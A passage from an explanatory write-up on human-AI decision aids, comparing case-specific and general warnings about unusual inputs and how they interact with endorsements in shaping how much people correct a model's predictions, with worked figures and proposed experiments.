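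Warnings on particular cases should lose their effect more slowly if they are rare and usually correct, but the check in the table can't produce warnings that are both. When half the products are unusual, 90% of the warnings are correct, but half of all products carry one. When 1% are unusual, only about 11% of products carry a warning, but nearly all of those warnings are false alarms.

### Which warning could offset spill-over

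In the earlier spill-over example, endorsements lower people's adjustment from 10 units to 2 on typical products and 8 on unusual ones. A general warning that makes people adjust by 2 more units on every product would bring unusual products back to 10, but it would also raise the adjustment on typical products to 4. If nine products in ten are typical, the average adjustment would rise from 2.6 units to 4.6. A warning that adds 2 units only on unusual products would raise the average to just 2.8.

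Warnings on particular cases are therefore the better remedy in principle. The apartment experiment also shows that they can make people correct a prediction more when it needs a larger correction. General warnings have weaker support. One of the three tissue experiments found a clear, selective benefit from a general warning, but the same message had little effect when the researchers repeated the test, and the instruction to be sceptical did not help.

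A case-by-case warning can't help with an unusual product that the check misses or endorses by mistake. For those products, the designer could ask people for their own estimates first, or give a general warning that states the range of the training data.

No experiment described here shows that warnings offset spill-over from endorsements. Data from DiSorbo and colleagues could test this, because one group saw only warnings and another saw both warnings and endorsements. If the second group adjusted the predictions for unusual cases less than the first, some spill-over remained despite the warnings, whereas equal adjustments would mean the warnings overcame any spill-over. A new experiment could also omit the warning from a few unusual cases to see what people do when a warning they normally get is missing.
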